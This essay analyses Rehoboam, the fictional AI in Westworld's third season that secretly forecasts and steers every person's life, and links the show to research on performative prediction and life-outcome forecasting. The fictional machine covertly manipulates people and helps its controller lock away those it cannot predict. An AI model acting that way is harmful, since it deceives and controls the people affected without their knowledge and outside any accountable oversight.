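# Rehoboam in Westworld: a hidden AI that plans human lives, and its exposure

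## The story of the season and the machine at its centre

Rehoboam is a fictional artificial intelligence in the third season of *Westworld*, a science-fiction series that Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created for HBO, based on Michael Crichton's 1973 film of the same name. HBO broadcast the season's eight episodes weekly from 15 March to 3 May 2020. Rehoboam forecasts every person's life and secretly steers people to keep society stable. An android named Dolores exposes it and helps bring it down.

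Most of the season takes place in a clean, green and prosperous-looking Los Angeles in the 2050s. The exact year is uncertain, but the plot doesn't depend on it. Jaworski's *‘Westworld’ reboots itself out of the park* gives it as 2058, which fits HBO's advance publicity. According to Rotten Tomatoes, that publicity described a "system" that lasted from 2039 to 2058. But Kincaid's *When Was Westworld?* (2021), which tried to reconcile the dates of all three seasons, found that the episodes put little emphasis on the year and that some of the backstories don't fit it. For instance, if the villain is as old as the actor who plays him, the destruction of Paris that he saw as a boy must have happened at about the time the season aired.

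Westworld is a theme park, one of several run by the company Delos, where rich visitors act out stories of the Old West among androids, which the show calls hosts. The guests usually have sex with the hosts or kill them, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Westworld* explains, and the hosts' programming stops them from killing guests. After each death, technicians repair the host's body, wipe its memory and send it out to repeat the same pre-written story, known as its loop. Dolores, the oldest host, plays a rancher's daughter, and she has been on her loop for decades when her memories start to come back. At the end of season 1 she shoots Robert Ford, the park's surviving co-creator, and begins a revolt. During season 2 she gets into the Forge, a store of data that Delos has secretly gathered on its guests, then escapes in a copy of the body of a Delos executive, Charlotte Hale. She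 takes with her a few pearls, the golf-ball-sized devices that hold a host's mind. Most of the other hosts pass into the Sublime, a digital world that humans cannot reach. Joy told the Los Angeles Times, in *This season, ‘Westworld’ imagines Los Angeles in 2058* (2020), that seeing a dark side of human nature in the park drove Dolores to get free and enter the human world. She arrives wanting revenge and a future for her own kind.

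Governments and businesses in the show's world rely on forecasts from Incite, a data company. Its main product, Rehoboam, is a quantum computer shaped like a huge glowing sphere. It holds a profile of each person, with records of their past, an assessment and a forecast. Engerraund Serac, the season's villain and secretly the richest man on Earth, designed the machine and controls it from hiding. His brother Jean Mi designed it with him and turned out to be one of the people it could not predict. Liam Dempsey Sr., who founded Incite, gave the brothers money and data and later took the credit. According to Westworld Wiki's *Rehoboam*, he falsely claimed to have designed the system in a single weekend. His son, Liam Dempsey Jr., has inherited the company and collects its awards but has no power over the machine. Caleb Nichols is a former soldier who works in construction by day and takes small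 criminal jobs by night.

Two hosts besides Dolores are important to the story. Maeve Millay, who played the madam of the park's brothel, can control other hosts and much of Delos's technology by thought alone, and she wants to get back to the daughter she had in her park storyline. Bernard Lowe was the park's head of programming until he discovered that he was a host, modelled on Ford's dead partner Arnold Weber.

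On screen, the Serac brothers build Rehoboam on Incite's data. Serac still lacks Delos's files on its guests, and his attempts to get them drive a good part of the plot. Faucheux (2021), in *Westworld, Seasons 2-3*, instead describes Rehoboam as forecasting from data that Delos collected.

### The eight episodes

The story picks up three months after the revolt. In episode 1, "Parce Domine", Dolores robs a retired Incite executive of most of his money and some confidential company files, then takes a false identity and starts a relationship with Liam Jr. He turns out to know very little. He tells her that he can't shut the system down or look into its workings, and that he would be killed for saying who can. His head of security, Martin Connells, interrupts them and tases Dolores. Planning to kill her, Connells orders a stolen car and lethal drugs through Rico, an app that pays freelancers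 to commit crimes. Caleb, one of those freelancers, makes the delivery. Dolores, who has been pretending to be unconscious, kills Connells's men and forces him to give her the name Serac. A host made to look like Connells then kills him and takes over his job. Dolores escapes with a gunshot wound, and Caleb finds her under an overpass.

Episode 2, "The Winter Line", turns to the other two hosts, Bernard and Maeve. The world blames Bernard for the massacre at the park. He goes back there by boat, finds that the security chief Ashley Stubbs (another host) still works, and concludes that Dolores has not tampered with his own code. Maeve wakes in a computer simulation of an Italian town under Nazi occupation, which she takes for another Delos park. She finds the simulation's limits and tries to break out, and next wakes in a real body with Serac in front of her. He had first thought that she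 was the danger to his system, but now he wants her to stop Dolores.

In "The Absence of Field", episode 3, the host who has replaced Charlotte Hale as head of Delos learns that the real Hale, now dead, was Serac's spy inside the company and had promised him the guests' data. Dolores has locked those files with an encryption key, so Serac needs her alive, or at least her memory. Caleb helps Dolores escape Serac's people and so becomes a target on Rico himself. She rescues him and shows him the data Rehoboam holds on him, including a forecast that he will kill himself, and he joins her.

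In episode 4, "The Mother of Exiles", Dolores and Caleb steal Liam's fortune and then go after him at a masked charity event, where Bernard and Stubbs have also come for him. Bernard thinks Dolores is replacing powerful humans with hosts, beginning with Liam, and The Ringer (2020) gives him partial credit. Liam is still human, but Connells has been replaced by a host with a copy of Dolores's mind. Hale and Sato, a Tokyo-style gangster boss, also carry copies. Maeve tracks Sato down after Serac promises to reunite her with her daughter, but Sato wounds her and leaves her for dead. The Hale copy has William, the ageing owner of Delos and for years the hosts' worst tormentor, committed to a mental institution.

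Episode 5, "Genre", tells two stories side by side. In flashback, Serac tells how he and Jean Mi survived the destruction of Paris as boys, concluded that humankind was heading for extinction and set out to build a god to prevent it. He also tells how he came to lock away the people the machine could not predict, including his brother, and how he killed Dempsey Sr. for objecting. In the present, Dolores and Caleb are on the run with Liam as their prisoner. Liam injects Caleb with a drug, the "genre" of the title, that makes the chase look and sound to him like a series of old films, from film noir to a love story. Liam still has to give up his private key to Rehoboam. The Connells copy, at Incite's headquarters, uses the key to take Serac's file and then, on Dolores's order, to send every person on the planet their own profile. Disorder starts within minutes. The copy blows himself up along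 with several of Serac's agents, and Ash, a criminal acquaintance of Caleb's, shoots Liam dead.

Serac takes over Delos in episode 6, "Decoherence". The Hale copy poisons the board and escapes with the host data. But she has grown attached to the real Hale's ex-husband and son, and Serac kills them both with a car bomb. She survives, badly burned, and blames Dolores as well as Serac. Maeve waits in the simulation while Serac's machines build new bodies for her and two allies. Bernard and Stubbs collect William from an institution that the staff have all but abandoned.

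In "Passed Pawn", episode 7, Dolores and Caleb go to Serac's facility in Sonora, Mexico, where he keeps an older machine named Solomon. The Ringer (2020) describes it as an early model that inherited some of Jean Mi's ways of thinking. There Caleb discovers that he is an outlier, one of the unpredictable people, and that Serac's doctors reconditioned him and altered his memories. He also learns that he killed his best friend, Francis. Solomon gives Caleb a strategy against Serac. Outside, Maeve is about to kill Dolores when Dolores sets off an electromagnetic pulse that disables both of them and Solomon.

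In the last episode, "Crisis Theory", Caleb carries Dolores's pearl to Los Angeles, where a spare body is waiting, and the two cross a rioting city towards Incite. Maeve and Dolores fight again. Dolores wins and lets her go, but the Hale copy, now her enemy, shuts her body down from a distance. Serac connects Dolores to Rehoboam and has a technician search her memories for the key to the Delos data, deleting each one as it goes by. The key isn't there, because she has hidden it in Bernard. Maeve catches Caleb before he can upload Solomon's strategy, but then notices that Serac is repeating words that Rehoboam feeds him through an earpiece. She changes sides and kills his guards. By then the machine answers to Caleb. The reason, as TVLine's *Westworld Season 3 Finale Recap* (2020) reads the scene, is that the last thing the search pulled out of Dolores's mind was Solomon's program. Caleb orders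 Rehoboam to erase itself, and it goes dark. (In the fourth season he and Maeve destroy a "last remaining" Rehoboam, and Westworld Wiki finds it unclear why the first erasure was not enough.)

### Shalmaneser and the line of kings

Rehoboam is the last of a series. By the time Dempsey Sr. loses patience in "Genre", the brothers have gone through about half a dozen versions, including Saul, David and Solomon. Jaworski explains the biblical order of the names in *‘Westworld’ pulls back the curtain on one of its most mysterious characters*. Saul was the first king of a united Israel, David succeeded him, and David's son Solomon built the temple. Under Solomon's son Rehoboam, the kingdom split in two, and he kept only Judah. A trailer dates the start of the Solomon build to 17 April 2039. That version was the first to show real promise, since it could work out the events of the previous few decades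 from historical data, but this does not impress Dempsey.

Nolan denies that the name comes from the Bible, though such a sequence makes that source look obvious. In an interview with the news site Insider, which Selcke's article on the name, *Westworld*, quotes at length, he mentioned his nine years of Catholic school but called Rehoboam a homage to *Stand on Zanzibar*, John Brunner's 1968 novel about an overcrowded future. In the novel, a corporation called General Technics owns an AI called Shalmaneser and keeps it in the lobby of its building. Nolan loved that idea, so he put Rehoboam in Incite's lobby. He said that technology companies now keep their hardware out of sight, partly because it needs so much power. Incite can put a quantum computer on show and let schoolchildren walk around it, as public relations, because looking at the sphere gives no clue to what it does, which only a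 handful of people might understand.

Selcke accepts that this explains the machine but not its name, and he is surely right, since the sequence Saul, David, Solomon and Rehoboam can't be an accident. Shalmaneser was also a king's name; Shalmaneser V ruled Assyria and Babylon in the eighth century BC. Selcke guesses that the show took the idea of naming computers after ancient kings from Brunner, then chose its own kings from the Bible. Nolan also remarked that the novel ends badly for most people but well enough for Shalmaneser, an outcome his own season doesn't copy.

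Brunner may not be the only source. Nolan's previous series, *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), revolved around a US government computer that read emails and watched security cameras to predict terrorist attacks. Kincaid thinks the third season of *Westworld* brings over all the same preoccupations, and even one of the actors. Rehoboam's predictions reach further than those of the earlier machine, which looked for crimes. In Kincaid's description, Rehoboam can predict "and therefore control" what every human on Earth will do.

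## How a forecast comes to decide a person's life

The word "therefore" in that description skips a step. Rehoboam's forecasts can decide a person's life only if somebody reads them and treats that person differently because of them. If Incite locked a perfect forecast of Caleb's life in a drawer, his life would go on as before. The season's first and third episodes show people treating Caleb differently because of his forecast.

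### Caleb's file

It begins with records. In "The Absence of Field" (episode 3), Dolores takes Caleb to a diner that he knows from childhood. His mother had her first schizophrenic episode there and abandoned him, and Dolores knows all about that day. As /Film's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3* retells her explanation, Incite fed everyone's raw data into its machine in the days before privacy laws, so the machine has a log of every part of everyone's life. (HBO's promotional website for Incite has a page on a Privacy Act of 2039, according to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3*.)

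The machine uses the log to build a composite of each person, then predicts that person's future from it. The composite seems to be a simulated version of the person that the machine can run forward to see how the life tends to end, which would explain why it gives a most likely outcome rather than a certainty. At the end of a pier, Dolores shows Caleb the prediction that he will probably kill himself there in ten to twelve years. According to Den of Geek, the prediction is based on a file that describes him as an unmarried former soldier, probably with post-traumatic stress, who often comes to this pier.

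Events can change the forecast. Earlier in the same episode, Dolores asks the Connells copy to look Caleb up. She learns that killers are after him and that Incite has already lowered its estimate of his life expectancy accordingly. Then she rescues him, which presumably changes the estimate again.

The forecast's effect on Caleb is clearest in a scene from two episodes earlier, in "Parce Domine" (episode 1). He has interviewed for a better job, and a caller tells him he hasn't got it. He asks how to improve his chances next time, but the caller he took for a recruiter is an automated voice, and he gets no answer. He goes back to Rico for another small crime. Over the phone, he tells his friend Francis, "They say it's a meritocracy," a system that picks the right people for the right jobs.

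At the pier, Dolores finally gives Caleb a reason for his rejections. Employers consult the forecasts, she says, and won't invest in a man who is going to kill himself, "but by not investing, they ensure the outcome." That leaves him construction work and petty crime. Elderkin, writing for Gizmodo, thinks this explains all of Caleb's rejections, and nothing in the two episodes contradicts that. The profile affects marriage and children in the same way, but work is the only case where the season shows the whole process.

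The machine also continues monitoring afterwards. Between scenes in episode 1, notices of "divergences", "anomalies" and "elevated scrutiny" fill the screen, which Den of Geek interprets as Rehoboam's running reports. A "divergence" could be a departure from what the machine predicted or from what somebody intended.

### Predicting, acting and planning

The show treats three activities as one. Predicting a life means estimating what will happen to a person, given how the world treats him. Employers, lenders or the police act on the prediction when they read it and change how they treat him. Planning a life means choosing an outcome, then arranging jobs and refusals to bring it about.

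An employer can do the first two without any plan. The companies that turn Caleb down don't need to wish him harm or even know about each other. Each avoids what looks like a bad hire, and they all reject him because they read the same file. If that fully explains his situation, the remedy is to change the rule employers follow. But if someone chose this life for him, a new hiring rule won't help, because the planner will find another way to keep him where he is.

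Liam Dempsey Jr. describes planning when he shows Dolores the sphere in episode 1. He says his father thought the world's biggest problem was unrealised potential, and believed the world would improve "if you could chart a course for every single person". Refinery29's *What We Learned About The Rehoboam Machine In The Westworld Premiere* also quotes Liam saying that the builders lost track of how many thoughts the machine has per second, then correcting "thoughts" to "strategies". A strategy, unlike a forecast, needs a goal. Dolores's phrase at the pier, "who they'll let you become", would fit either a crowd of cautious employers or a single planner.

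Recaps tend to blur the difference between predicting a person's life and deciding it. /Film says the machine predicts and so dictates, Elderkin says it predetermines whole futures, and Den of Geek describes the subject as determinism, the idea that earlier causes fix everything that happens. Determinism is the wrong label for Dolores's complaint. It would have applied before Incite existed too, yet she tells Caleb that a man like him might have had a chance before the system. She is objecting to a policy that people can drop.

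Later episodes make clear that Serac plans people's lives, but employers acting on a forecast are enough to produce everything Dolores describes in the pier scene. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of that situation in some detail.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they aim to predict.

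In ordinary machine learning, a model has adjustable settings, written θ, and the data come from a fixed source, the distribution D. Training looks for the θ with the smallest average error. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the mix of people and outcomes that results once decision-makers use the model with settings θ. Change the model and the world it describes changes too. The performative risk of a model is its average error in the world that it has helped to make:

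PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ)

Z stands for one person's features and outcome, ℓ for the penalty the model pays for a wrong prediction about that person, and E for the average over everyone. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. Performative stability is a different property:

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θₛ)

Suppose we deploy a model, everyone reacts to it, and we collect the new data. The model is stable if it is also the one that fits those data best. The second formula scores every alternative on the data that result from deploying θₛ, rather than on the data that would result from deploying that alternative.

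Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast need not have the lowest performative risk. For illustration, suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the forecaster predicts 50%, and rises by a fifth of a percentage point for every point added to the forecast. A forecaster who predicts 70% sees heads 74% of the time, and one who updates to 74% sees 74.8%. The process settles at the stable forecast of 75%, which matches the resulting chance of heads. Yet the forecast with the lowest performative risk, scored by squared error, is about 83%, even though heads then comes up only about 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which outweighs the error from exaggerating. In the same way, a machine tuned only for low error could end up making people more predictable, even if nobody planned it.

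A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people act on it, while a self-consistent forecast is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. An eclipse forecast is self-consistent but not self-fulfilling, because people's reactions can't move the moon. Caleb's forecast is both if Dolores is right about it and it comes true. Other forecasts defeat themselves. For example, a warning of heavy traffic on one road can send enough drivers to another road to clear the first. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both predictions that come true through their own influence and predictions that become inaccurate because of it.

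In a hypothetical group of job applicants, 10% will quit within a year if employers hire them into good jobs. If employers refuse them, they take worse jobs, and 30% will quit those. Employers refuse any group with a forecast quit rate above 20%.

| Forecast share who quit | What employers do | Share who quit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Hire | 10% | Forecast correct |
| 15% | Hire | 10% | Too high; the next forecast falls to 10% |
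| 25% | Refuse | 30% | Too low; the next forecast rises to 30% |
| 30% | Refuse | 30% | Forecast correct |

Forecasts of 10% and 30% both come true about the same people. Employers who started with a guess of 15% would correct it to 10% and keep hiring the group, while employers who started at 25% would correct it to 30% and keep refusing. Both sets of employers could point to an excellent record, so accuracy can't be used to tell which forecast was fair.

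The sharp cut-off makes this possible. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the penalty for errors is suitably curved and a small change in the model never has an outsized effect on the outcomes. Here, moving the forecast from 20% to 21% triples the number of people who quit. The coin has no such cut-off and only one stable forecast.

In this case, performative risk is lower for the fair forecast. The average squared error is 0.09 with the forecast of 10% and 0.21 with the forecast of 30%. But the error is lower only because a group in which 10% quit is more uniform than one in which 30% do. Suppose refusal were far more damaging, so that 95% of the refused applicants quit. The error of a 95% forecast would be 0.0475, and the performatively optimal forecast would be the one that leads nearly everyone to quit.

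Researchers in the field know that stability is a weak guarantee. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes self-fulfilling cases in which stability is "a vacuous guarantee of performance", and argues that finding a reliable model requires looking beyond the data that the model produced. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) observes that most papers since 2020 have still looked for stable models, because finding optimal ones requires much stricter assumptions. A forecast can also influence events and be accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that reshape the data yet make predictions that no practical test could distinguish from the true outcomes. It then discusses whether such predictors are worth having, which is the right question to ask about Rehoboam.

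Knowing how the refused applicants would have done in good jobs would settle the matter in the hiring example. Employers could find out by hiring a few of them at random. As long as they follow the cut-off, they never see how these applicants do in good jobs, and the only refused people in their records are ones who quit. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic trade-off: the more a prediction changes the world, the less one can learn from the world afterwards. In the paper's worst case, the people already in the data seem to confirm the predictions, while the wider population does the opposite. The paper illustrates its results with real data on using predictions to assign people to job training.

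Dolores's line about investment is therefore a stronger claim than it sounds. She says that the refusals will cause Caleb's death, and his death at the pier would not prove it. If 30% of the applicants quit whatever job they got, a forecast of 30% would come true just as reliably, and the refusals would have changed nothing. The diner and the war might weigh more with Caleb than his work does. Dolores is recruiting him when she says it, and she offers no comparison with a similar man whom someone did hire. Her account is still the more plausible one, because years of unexplained rejection would hurt almost anybody, but the file can't establish it. (The season later reveals Caleb as an outlier, which makes such a precise forecast about him odd in any case.)

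*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes classifying predictive systems by how strongly they change their surroundings and how much those changes matter. Rehoboam would be at the top of both scales. Real scoring systems are milder. For example, Shoshana Wodinsky, the reporter Elderkin interviews, says some marketers rank potential customers with "desirability scores" based on their education, income, criminal record and shopping history.

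### How far anyone can predict a life

All of this works even with crude forecasts. The employers in the example needed only one number for a whole group. The pier scene requires much more, because the machine has to predict, a decade ahead, how and where one man will die, and the date to within two years.

The best-known test of how well researchers can predict lives appeared on 30 March 2020, by coincidence the day after HBO broadcast that scene. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest they ran in 2017 using data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine through interviews with parents and teachers, psychological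 tests and notes on the home. They also received six outcomes from age fifteen for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit, whether the household had been evicted, whether it had suffered material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the main caregiver had joined a job-training programme.

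The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everybody. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables picked by an expert did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than any of them were to the actual outcomes, so the teams had probably found most of what standard methods could get from the data.

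That evidence is old, and it concerned six outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that it can't show that lives are inherently unpredictable, since other outcomes, or larger and richer data, might give better scores. It does support the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data researchers usually have are likely to be poor.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, have since addressed the first of those gaps. They tried to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a model that used a single variable was 0.01.

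Some things were much easier to predict. The highest score was 0.63, for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent. The child's height came next, and household income reached 0.53. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did nearly as well as the winning model. The study is limited because its results so far rest on 2,121 families, it predicted six years ahead, and it deliberately left out newer methods such as models pretrained on many other tables of data. Education is also not always as hard to predict as the Challenge's school grades were. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a study of people born in Britain in 1958, reached 0.38 for education by age 33, using essays, teachers' ratings and genetic scores.

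Rehoboam has far more data than any survey, and its closest real counterpart is a national register. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used Denmark's registers, which record jobs, income, addresses and hospital diagnoses day by day for a country of six million. They represented each life as a sequence of coded events, much like sentences, and used these sequences to train life2vec, a model with the same kind of architecture as language models. One task was to predict which young and middle-aged adults would die in the four years after the start of 2016. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about 11% better than the alternatives.

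The press called life2vec a death calculator. Scientific American gave its accuracy as about 78% but warned that it was hard to know what accuracy meant here. One difficulty is that most people of the age studied survive any four-year period. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, the health-data researcher Christina Silcox said she wouldn't quit her job and go to the Bahamas because of such a prediction. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died although the model had placed them among the safest. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack. They also state that the rules on the Danish data strictly forbid using life2vec for automated decisions about individuals, which is how employers in the show use Rehoboam.

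Length of life is even harder to predict from ordinary social data. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best of several algorithms had an R² of 0.013, so its predictions barely separated people who would die early from those who would die late. Most of the predictions fell between the ages of 76 and 82.

The toughest recent test concerns having children, one of the matters Rehoboam decides. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used a survey with 1,382 usable respondents. Others used registers of the whole population, which covered about six million people in the age group, with most records going back to the mid-1990s. The study scored models by F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model finds with the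 share of its predicted births that are correct; a perfect score is 1. The best register model scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of the people it predicted would have one did not. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned large language model both scored 0.57. The best survey model scored 0.76, though births were more common in that sample, which raises the score.

The register model gained almost nothing from data on more than about 100,000 people, so size was not the obstacle. The most helpful information was whether people intended to have a child and when, which registers do not record. A model that used that answer alone scored 0.64 on the survey, and only 38% of the survey models beat it.

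Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any forecaster could reach. They simulated couples whose ages, relationships and intentions the forecaster knew perfectly, leaving only the month of conception, the survival of the pregnancy and the failure of contraception to chance. The best possible score was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births come from failed contraception. The teams submitted their entries in 2024, and today's models might come closer to that limit. But a better model won't raise the limit much unless someone can also measure what happens in the body month by month.

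The closest real counterpart to the composite is a model that writes out whole lives. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) further trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the biographies of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. Given a life up to some point, it predicts the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, and both the event and the person's age 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best older method. The older method is close behind on the type of event alone, at 58.2%, partly because many life events follow routinely from earlier ones, as leaving the army follows joining it, so the new model's main advantage is in timing. It can also continue a life to the end of the record, 23 years on average, with about eight corrections needed to match what happened. When the event is given and the model has to predict only the date, it is off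 by 4.2 years on average.

That is a large advance, and a kind of composite. But the life it produces, though plausible, usually differs in its details from the one the person went on to live. When the next event was a death, it predicted death 29.8% of the time and otherwise nearly always predicted an illness. Caleb's file contains a stronger prediction, about a rarer event and a man who is still alive.

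Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the American study to find out why their lives were hard to predict. Drawing on that work, Cantrell and colleagues give two reasons to expect forecasts to get worse further into the future: small differences between people have time to grow, and important events intervene. Episode 1 ends with such an event. Rehoboam could not have predicted from Caleb's purchases and hospital visits that a wounded android would be lying under an overpass on his way home.

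Still, Rehoboam can read everyone's calls and messages, which none of these researchers could, and it might detect the intentions that made so much difference to the Dutch forecasts. Its bigger advantage is that people obey it, whereas all of these studies measured lives that nobody was holding to a forecast. Salganik and colleagues remark that when a person's past predicts the future well, this can be a sign of a rigid society, and a society in which all employers consult one file would be very rigid. Jobs and incomes would become easier to predict, because people could no longer leave the class they had been assigned. It is easy to predict that Caleb will stay a construction worker if every better employer has already read the prediction. Employers' refusals could also raise his risk of death, perhaps by a lot, but they couldn't determine that he would die at the pier or in which year.

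## Ruling people in secret and removing those who cannot be predicted

Employers who turn Caleb down because of his forecast never tell him so, though they could. The whole society depends on this kind of silence. Covert order is social stability produced by steering people who do not know they are being steered. It differs from the more familiar methods a government might have used on Caleb.

A law could bar men with Caleb's history from skilled work. It would be cruel, but he could read it, challenge it in court or campaign against it. Even Thomas Hobbes, who wanted rulers to have almost unlimited power, held in *Leviathan* (1651) that they must make their laws known to the people who must obey them. Propaganda could tell Caleb that construction is noble work and ambition is foolish. Its claims might be false and its funding hidden, but the message has to reach him, so he has a chance to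 doubt it. A nudge changes how options are presented but leaves them all available, as when a job site lists construction first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in *Nudge* (2008), exclude anything that forbids an option or makes it much more expensive.

Rehoboam takes options away. It closes the better job to Caleb, who has been led to think he lost it in a fair competition. Barría-Rodríguez (2021), in *Westworld y el canon conservador*, compares the system to policies from behavioural economics whose supposed beneficiaries don't know what the policies are for. Caleb is similarly ignorant, but the comparison doesn't account for the options Rehoboam removes.

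### Who knows what

Incite openly displays Rehoboam in its lobby, where schoolchildren can walk around it. The public presumably knows that the company sells forecasts, but not how far they determine who gets a job or has children. Employers knowingly use the forecasts, though nothing suggests that they know of a larger plan.

Liam Dempsey Jr. knows more than they do. His glasses let him read the profile of anyone he looks at. He also holds a private key, but Kotaku Australia says it works only at the Node, in Incite's headquarters. He has no power over the machine and is afraid to name the man who does.

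Heads of state know Serac personally. In "Genre" (episode 5), he gives orders to the president of Brazil. Barría-Rodríguez describes him threatening to devalue the country's currency and remove the president from power unless the president stops a violent regional movement. According to Signal Horizon's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5, Genre, Recap and Review*, Serac demands a truce with political dissidents and threatens a coup in which the president's family will die. Serac says he will be back in six weeks to talk to the next leader.

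The Ringer's *Who Can Stop Dolores on ‘Westworld’?* asks where the world's governments were while one company became this powerful. The scene suggests part of an answer. Serac deals with leaders in private, and a president who told the voters about it would have to admit whose orders he had been following. Serac's control is hidden from the Brazilian public, who think their president makes the decisions, but not from the president, who knows who is threatening him.

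### The death of Liam Dempsey Sr.

Dempsey, Liam's father, had paid for the machine and taken the profits for about ten years before he became curious about how it worked. He then finds Jean Mi in a building full of cells. Serac explains that the prisoners are outliers and that it is possible to edit people. Dempsey objects that "you can't geld humankind" (quoted in Stamp, *Westworld episode 5 season 3 recap*). Later Serac takes him to the wreck of a plane, kills him there and passes the death off as a crash.

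Recaps differ on whether Dempsey meant to go public. The Ringer says that he tried to and that Serac killed him before he could. Jaworski says only that Serac would not risk it. In the dialogue, Dempsey says that Serac has gone too far and "I can't be a party to this", but he doesn't threaten to tell anyone. Serac is more explicit about the public, telling him that humanity goes extinct in every scenario in which people learn the truth. Serac, who had already arranged the crash, certainly killed Dempsey to keep him quiet, but it is less certain that Dempsey had decided to talk.

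Kotaku Australia explains that Dempsey thought he was safe because he had used Rehoboam to check that Serac wouldn't harm him. Serac replies that there are brief moments, a "bubble of agency", that the machine can't foresee. This is hard to reconcile with Serac having crashed a plane in advance.

The murder also shows that Serac applies his own rule selectively. He locked up his brother, Jean Mi, partly because Jean Mi had been running scenarios in which Dempsey was murdered. TV Obsessive finds this grimly ironic, since Serac goes on to commit the murder himself. Rehoboam failed to predict the murder, and Serac fears this kind of violence from outliers, yet he exempts himself from confinement.

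### What happens to outliers

Serac describes the original problem in his narration of "Genre". "In every projection the world came unglued," he says, because the machine could neither predict nor control some people. In "Passed Pawn" (episode 7), Solomon, the older machine in Mexico, tells Caleb what became of them. Dolores tells Solomon that the world it helped to make works only when people like Jean Mi are removed from it.

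At first Rehoboam got rid of outliers by putting them in danger. Serac tells Dempsey that it sends them to places such as war zones, "a wood-chipper to eat them up and spit them out". Barría-Rodríguez notes that it also stopped them from having children. Serac presents his facilities as the humane alternative and asks whether helping these people isn't better than killing them. Dempsey answers that Serac is changing them, not helping them.

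According to Den of Geek, Serac first put thousands of people into suspended animation. When he realised that he couldn't go on storing people in such numbers, he used Solomon to develop reconditioning. The patient sits strapped into a chair, wearing goggles that force him to relive terrible memories, and a therapist opens with "Let's start from the beginning." The treatment can also replace his memories.

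Editing works on about one patient in ten. The others are put into cryogenic sleep until someone finds a way to edit them. The system files outliers under U, for "undesirables", and usually marks them as dead or missing, according to Jaworski in *‘Westworld’ unveils Dolores’ master plan*. William is also in this category, and the system already lists him as dead though he is walking around the institution with Bernard and Stubbs.

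The Ringer's *The Host Revolution on ‘Westworld’ Will Be Led by a Human* (2020) asks why Serac didn't simply kill these people instead of paying so much to store them. The reason is probably his brother, Jean Mi, who is among the frozen. In a recording for Jean Mi, Serac promises to restore him as a better version of himself. Serac hopes to get his brother back, so he has to keep at least one outlier alive, and he seems to have persuaded himself that all the others are waiting for the same cure.

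The system treats predictable people more gently because steering depends on prediction. To steer someone, the machine has to estimate P(y | a), the probability that the person will do y if it arranges a. Suppose it knows that refusing a certain clerk a loan will cut the chance that he moves abroad from 60% to 10%. A refusal is then enough, and the clerk never notices that anyone has interfered. With an outlier the machine doesn't know these probabilities, so a refusal might do nothing or might drive him to do the very thing it was supposed to prevent. What remains is anything that works however he responds, such as a locked cell or a freezer. The system can be mild towards most people because it is accurate about them. (Mild is a relative term here, since it includes forbidding some of them to have children.)

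Removing outliers also makes the machine look more accurate than it is. If 950 of 1,000 people are easy to predict, with an average squared error of 0.02, and the other 50 are outliers, with an average of 0.5, the average for everyone is 0.044. Freezing the 50 outliers lowers it to 0.02 without improving the machine's predictions for anyone else.

People can be hard to predict without being dangerous, and Serac partly admits this when he tells Dempsey, "Somewhere in this group is an agitator who will destroy the world." If he means one person, and there are 5,000 people in storage, then 4,999 of them are there because he can't tell them apart from the agitator. Even if preventing extinction could justify storing them, that wouldn't show that these particular people are a threat. Barría-Rodríguez is too lenient in saying that the system contains problem individuals and doesn't eliminate them,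 since Serac himself says the wars were meant to eliminate such people.

### Jean Mi and Caleb

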